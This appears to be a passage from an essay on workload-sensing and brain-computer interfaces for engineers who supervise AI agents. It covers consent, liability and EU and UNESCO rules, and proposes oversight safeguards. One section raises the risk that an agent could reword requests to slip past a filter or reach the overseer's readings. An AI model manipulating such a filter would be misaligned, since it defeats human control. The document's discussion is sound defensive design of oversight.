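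The recognition response used in image triage is a harder case. The same paper describes interfaces of this type as reading attention that the user chooses to direct. *Brain-Computer Interface tool use and the Contemplation Conundrum* (Mehta, 2025) describes them as relying on involuntary responses. Each description is partly right, because an analyst chooses to look for trucks but can't choose whether her brain reacts to a particular picture.

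Her agreement to the task is enough if her brain response only puts a picture on a list for a closer look, but not if it approves a missile strike or a deletion. Recognising a truck doesn't settle what to do about it, since a medic and a gunner might both recognise the same one. Near misses also evoke the response, and a command that appals her might too. A brain response could more reasonably trigger a pause, because a false pause delays her by a minute and she still makes the decision.

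*Active* interfaces, which the user operates deliberately, raise a different problem. Mehta considers a paralysed man who plays computer chess by imagining the cursor's movements. His intention leads him to imagine a movement, which the implant turns into a command. But people can imagine several movements while intending only one. Mehta argues that if the implant picks up the wrong one, the result may be voluntary, because the man was willingly imagining, but unintentional.

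A careful overseer imagines what an action will do before she approves it. Without a separate confirmation step, an interface could register that thought as approval.

Ethicists disagree about who should answer for such errors. *Ethical aspects of brain computer interfaces* (2017) reports that some compare the user to a driver, a parent or a dog's owner, each responsible for something they don't fully control. Most researchers in a survey of the field agreed that users are responsible for what they do through an interface. Other ethicists would treat an unintended action as a defect in the device. Rainey, Maslen and Savulescu (2020) hold that some actions through a brain interface may need to be judged ethically in a different way from ordinary ones. According to Mehta, they argue that users can lack control over how the action unfolds, which makes it resemble an involuntary one.

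The comparison with a dog's owner works best for someone who chose the device and can leave it at home, and badly for an employee whose employer chose and configured it. *Understanding the Ethical Issues of Brain-Computer Interfaces (BCIs)* (2024) describes a proposal that handles the employee's case better by tying a user's liability to how much control each type of interface gives them. An engineer wearing a passive gauge would then bear little or no liability for what it triggers, but she would still answer for what she knowingly approves.

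### The case for letting the system step in

An overloaded person, such as an engineer with a growing queue, has little control to lose because she is already failing to supervise much of what her agents do. If the system slows the agents down, as in the US Air Force's drone experiment, she gains influence over the result.

Pilots and drivers already accept such help. Some F-16 fighters have software that pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground, without any action by the pilot, who may have blacked out. The software has saved several lives. New cars in the European Union must warn drowsy drivers. *Analyzing Passive BCI Signals to Control Adaptive Automation Devices* (2019) describes a system tested in a real driving environment. When the driver's brain activity indicated high workload, the system interrupted a side task meant to resemble using the car's information displays,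 but it left the driving to the driver.

The engineer can also decide in advance when the software should step in. If she sets a rule in the morning that routine requests wait whenever her queue passes ten, any delays that afternoon reflect her reasons, as long as she understands the rule and can change it.

These are good arguments for slowing the machine, removing distractions and preventing disasters that everyone wants to avoid, but weaker ones for letting software approve actions in the engineer's place. The fighter's software acts for a few seconds based on the aircraft's position, and almost every pilot would want it to. But whether to delete an old archive depends on what the company values, which no measurement of the engineer's brain can reveal.

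Operators' acceptance of a system doesn't prove that its design is good either. *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control* (2023) links a system's reliability to how much control operators feel and how acceptable they find the system, but reliability also leads people to stop checking.

### Protecting the overseer's authority

The most important choice is what the software does with a request when the engineer is overloaded. Holding the request should be the default, including when a sensor fails, because she can still refuse it later, whereas if the software approves it, she may only be able to undo the damage. Liu and Xu would let AI handle low-risk routine tasks alone but leave the final decision on high-risk ones to people. On that principle, the engineer's mental state could affect when she considers an irreversible deletion, but the decision would always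 be hers.

Several other safeguards would help:

- **Consent to handoffs.** Army pilots understood their situation better when they chose the handovers themselves. To avoid constant questions, the engineer could list at the start of a shift the kinds of request that software may hold without asking. Anything else would need her agreement at the time.
- **Visible reasons.** "Twelve restarts on hold until 3:20 because your queue passed ten" gives her something to check. An icon for "high workload" doesn't.
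- **Override.** She should be able to take work back with one click, without a written explanation and without her manager counting it against her.
- **A log of what the system withheld.** If software approves 96 requests in a shift, reading them all at 20 seconds each would take 32 minutes. She could review a random sample and every action that is hard to reverse.
- **Independence.** The agent should have no access to her readings, the threshold or the log, and a separate team should be responsible for them.

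It is difficult to make a filter fully independent of the agent, because to sort requests, the filter has to read what the agent wrote. It is safer to sort them by facts the agent can't reword, such as which files a command can change.

An engineer who can't refuse the sensors may find these safeguards hard to use. She might hesitate to override a system that reports on her to her manager.

### Consent and mental privacy at work

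UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. According to UNESCO's 2026 guide to it, use at work should be strictly voluntary. Workers should opt in individually, be free to opt out at any time, and share in the decision to introduce the technology. Employers should not use the data for purposes that workers haven't agreed to, or collect it outside working hours. The recommendation also covers eye-tracking and heart-rate data used to infer mental states, so an employer couldn't avoid it by replacing an EEG cap with a camera. Under the recommendation, governments should also address nudging and *closed-loop* environments, which respond to a person's state and influence it in turn.

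The text is not legally binding, as Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics* notes. Voluntary consent is also hard to guarantee when the engineer might miss a promotion by refusing. An employer that considers the gauge necessary for safety may be unwilling to let anyone who refuses it supervise the agent. An alternative that measures the engineer's queue instead of her brain would give her a real choice.

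Binding laws on neural data vary. In 2023, Chile's Supreme Court ordered the headset maker Emotiv to delete a former senator's brain data. In 2024, Colorado and California added neural data to the sensitive information their privacy laws cover. Colorado's law doesn't protect people as employees. California's does, but its definition of neural data excludes information inferred from non-neural data, so an estimate of overload based on pupil size may not qualify.

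The EU AI Act bans AI systems that infer emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (2025) limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, which they define to include EEG, heartbeat, eye tracking and typing patterns. Whether the ban applies therefore depends largely on what an employer says it is measuring.

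| What the system infers about a worker | Treatment in the guidelines |
|---|---|
| A pilot's or driver's fatigue, to prevent accidents | Outside the ban, because fatigue is a physical state |
| Anxiety or boredom in general | Banned |
| Stress or poor concentration that creates a specific danger, for example near dangerous machines | Allowed, but not for assessing performance |
| Mental workload | Unclear, since it lies between fatigue and stress |

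The safety exception protects life and health, but not property, so an air traffic control centre could probably rely on it, while a company protecting its databases probably couldn't. The company would have to argue that workload isn't an emotion. That is plausible, but the same change in theta waves might indicate effort, drowsiness or boredom, which the law treats differently. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* (2026) warns that the line between emotions and fatigue is thin. It also describes the ban's coverage of *intentions* as unclear, which would matter for an interface that predicted whether the engineer was about to refuse a request.

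Authorities have yet to settle these questions. The ban has applied since February 2025, but the forum's overview, *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, reports that nobody had announced any enforcement a year later. Data protection law has had more effect. In 2022, Hungary's regulator ordered Budapest Bank to stop analysing emotions in recorded voices, and stressed that employees are in a vulnerable position.

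A workload gauge that the ban doesn't cover may still count as high-risk. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI that allocates tasks according to workers' individual behaviour or personal characteristics. That could include software that takes requests away from an engineer when her brain activity changes. If so, Article 14 will require human oversight of that software too, and her employer will need someone who can understand the gauge, notice when it is wrong and switch it off.
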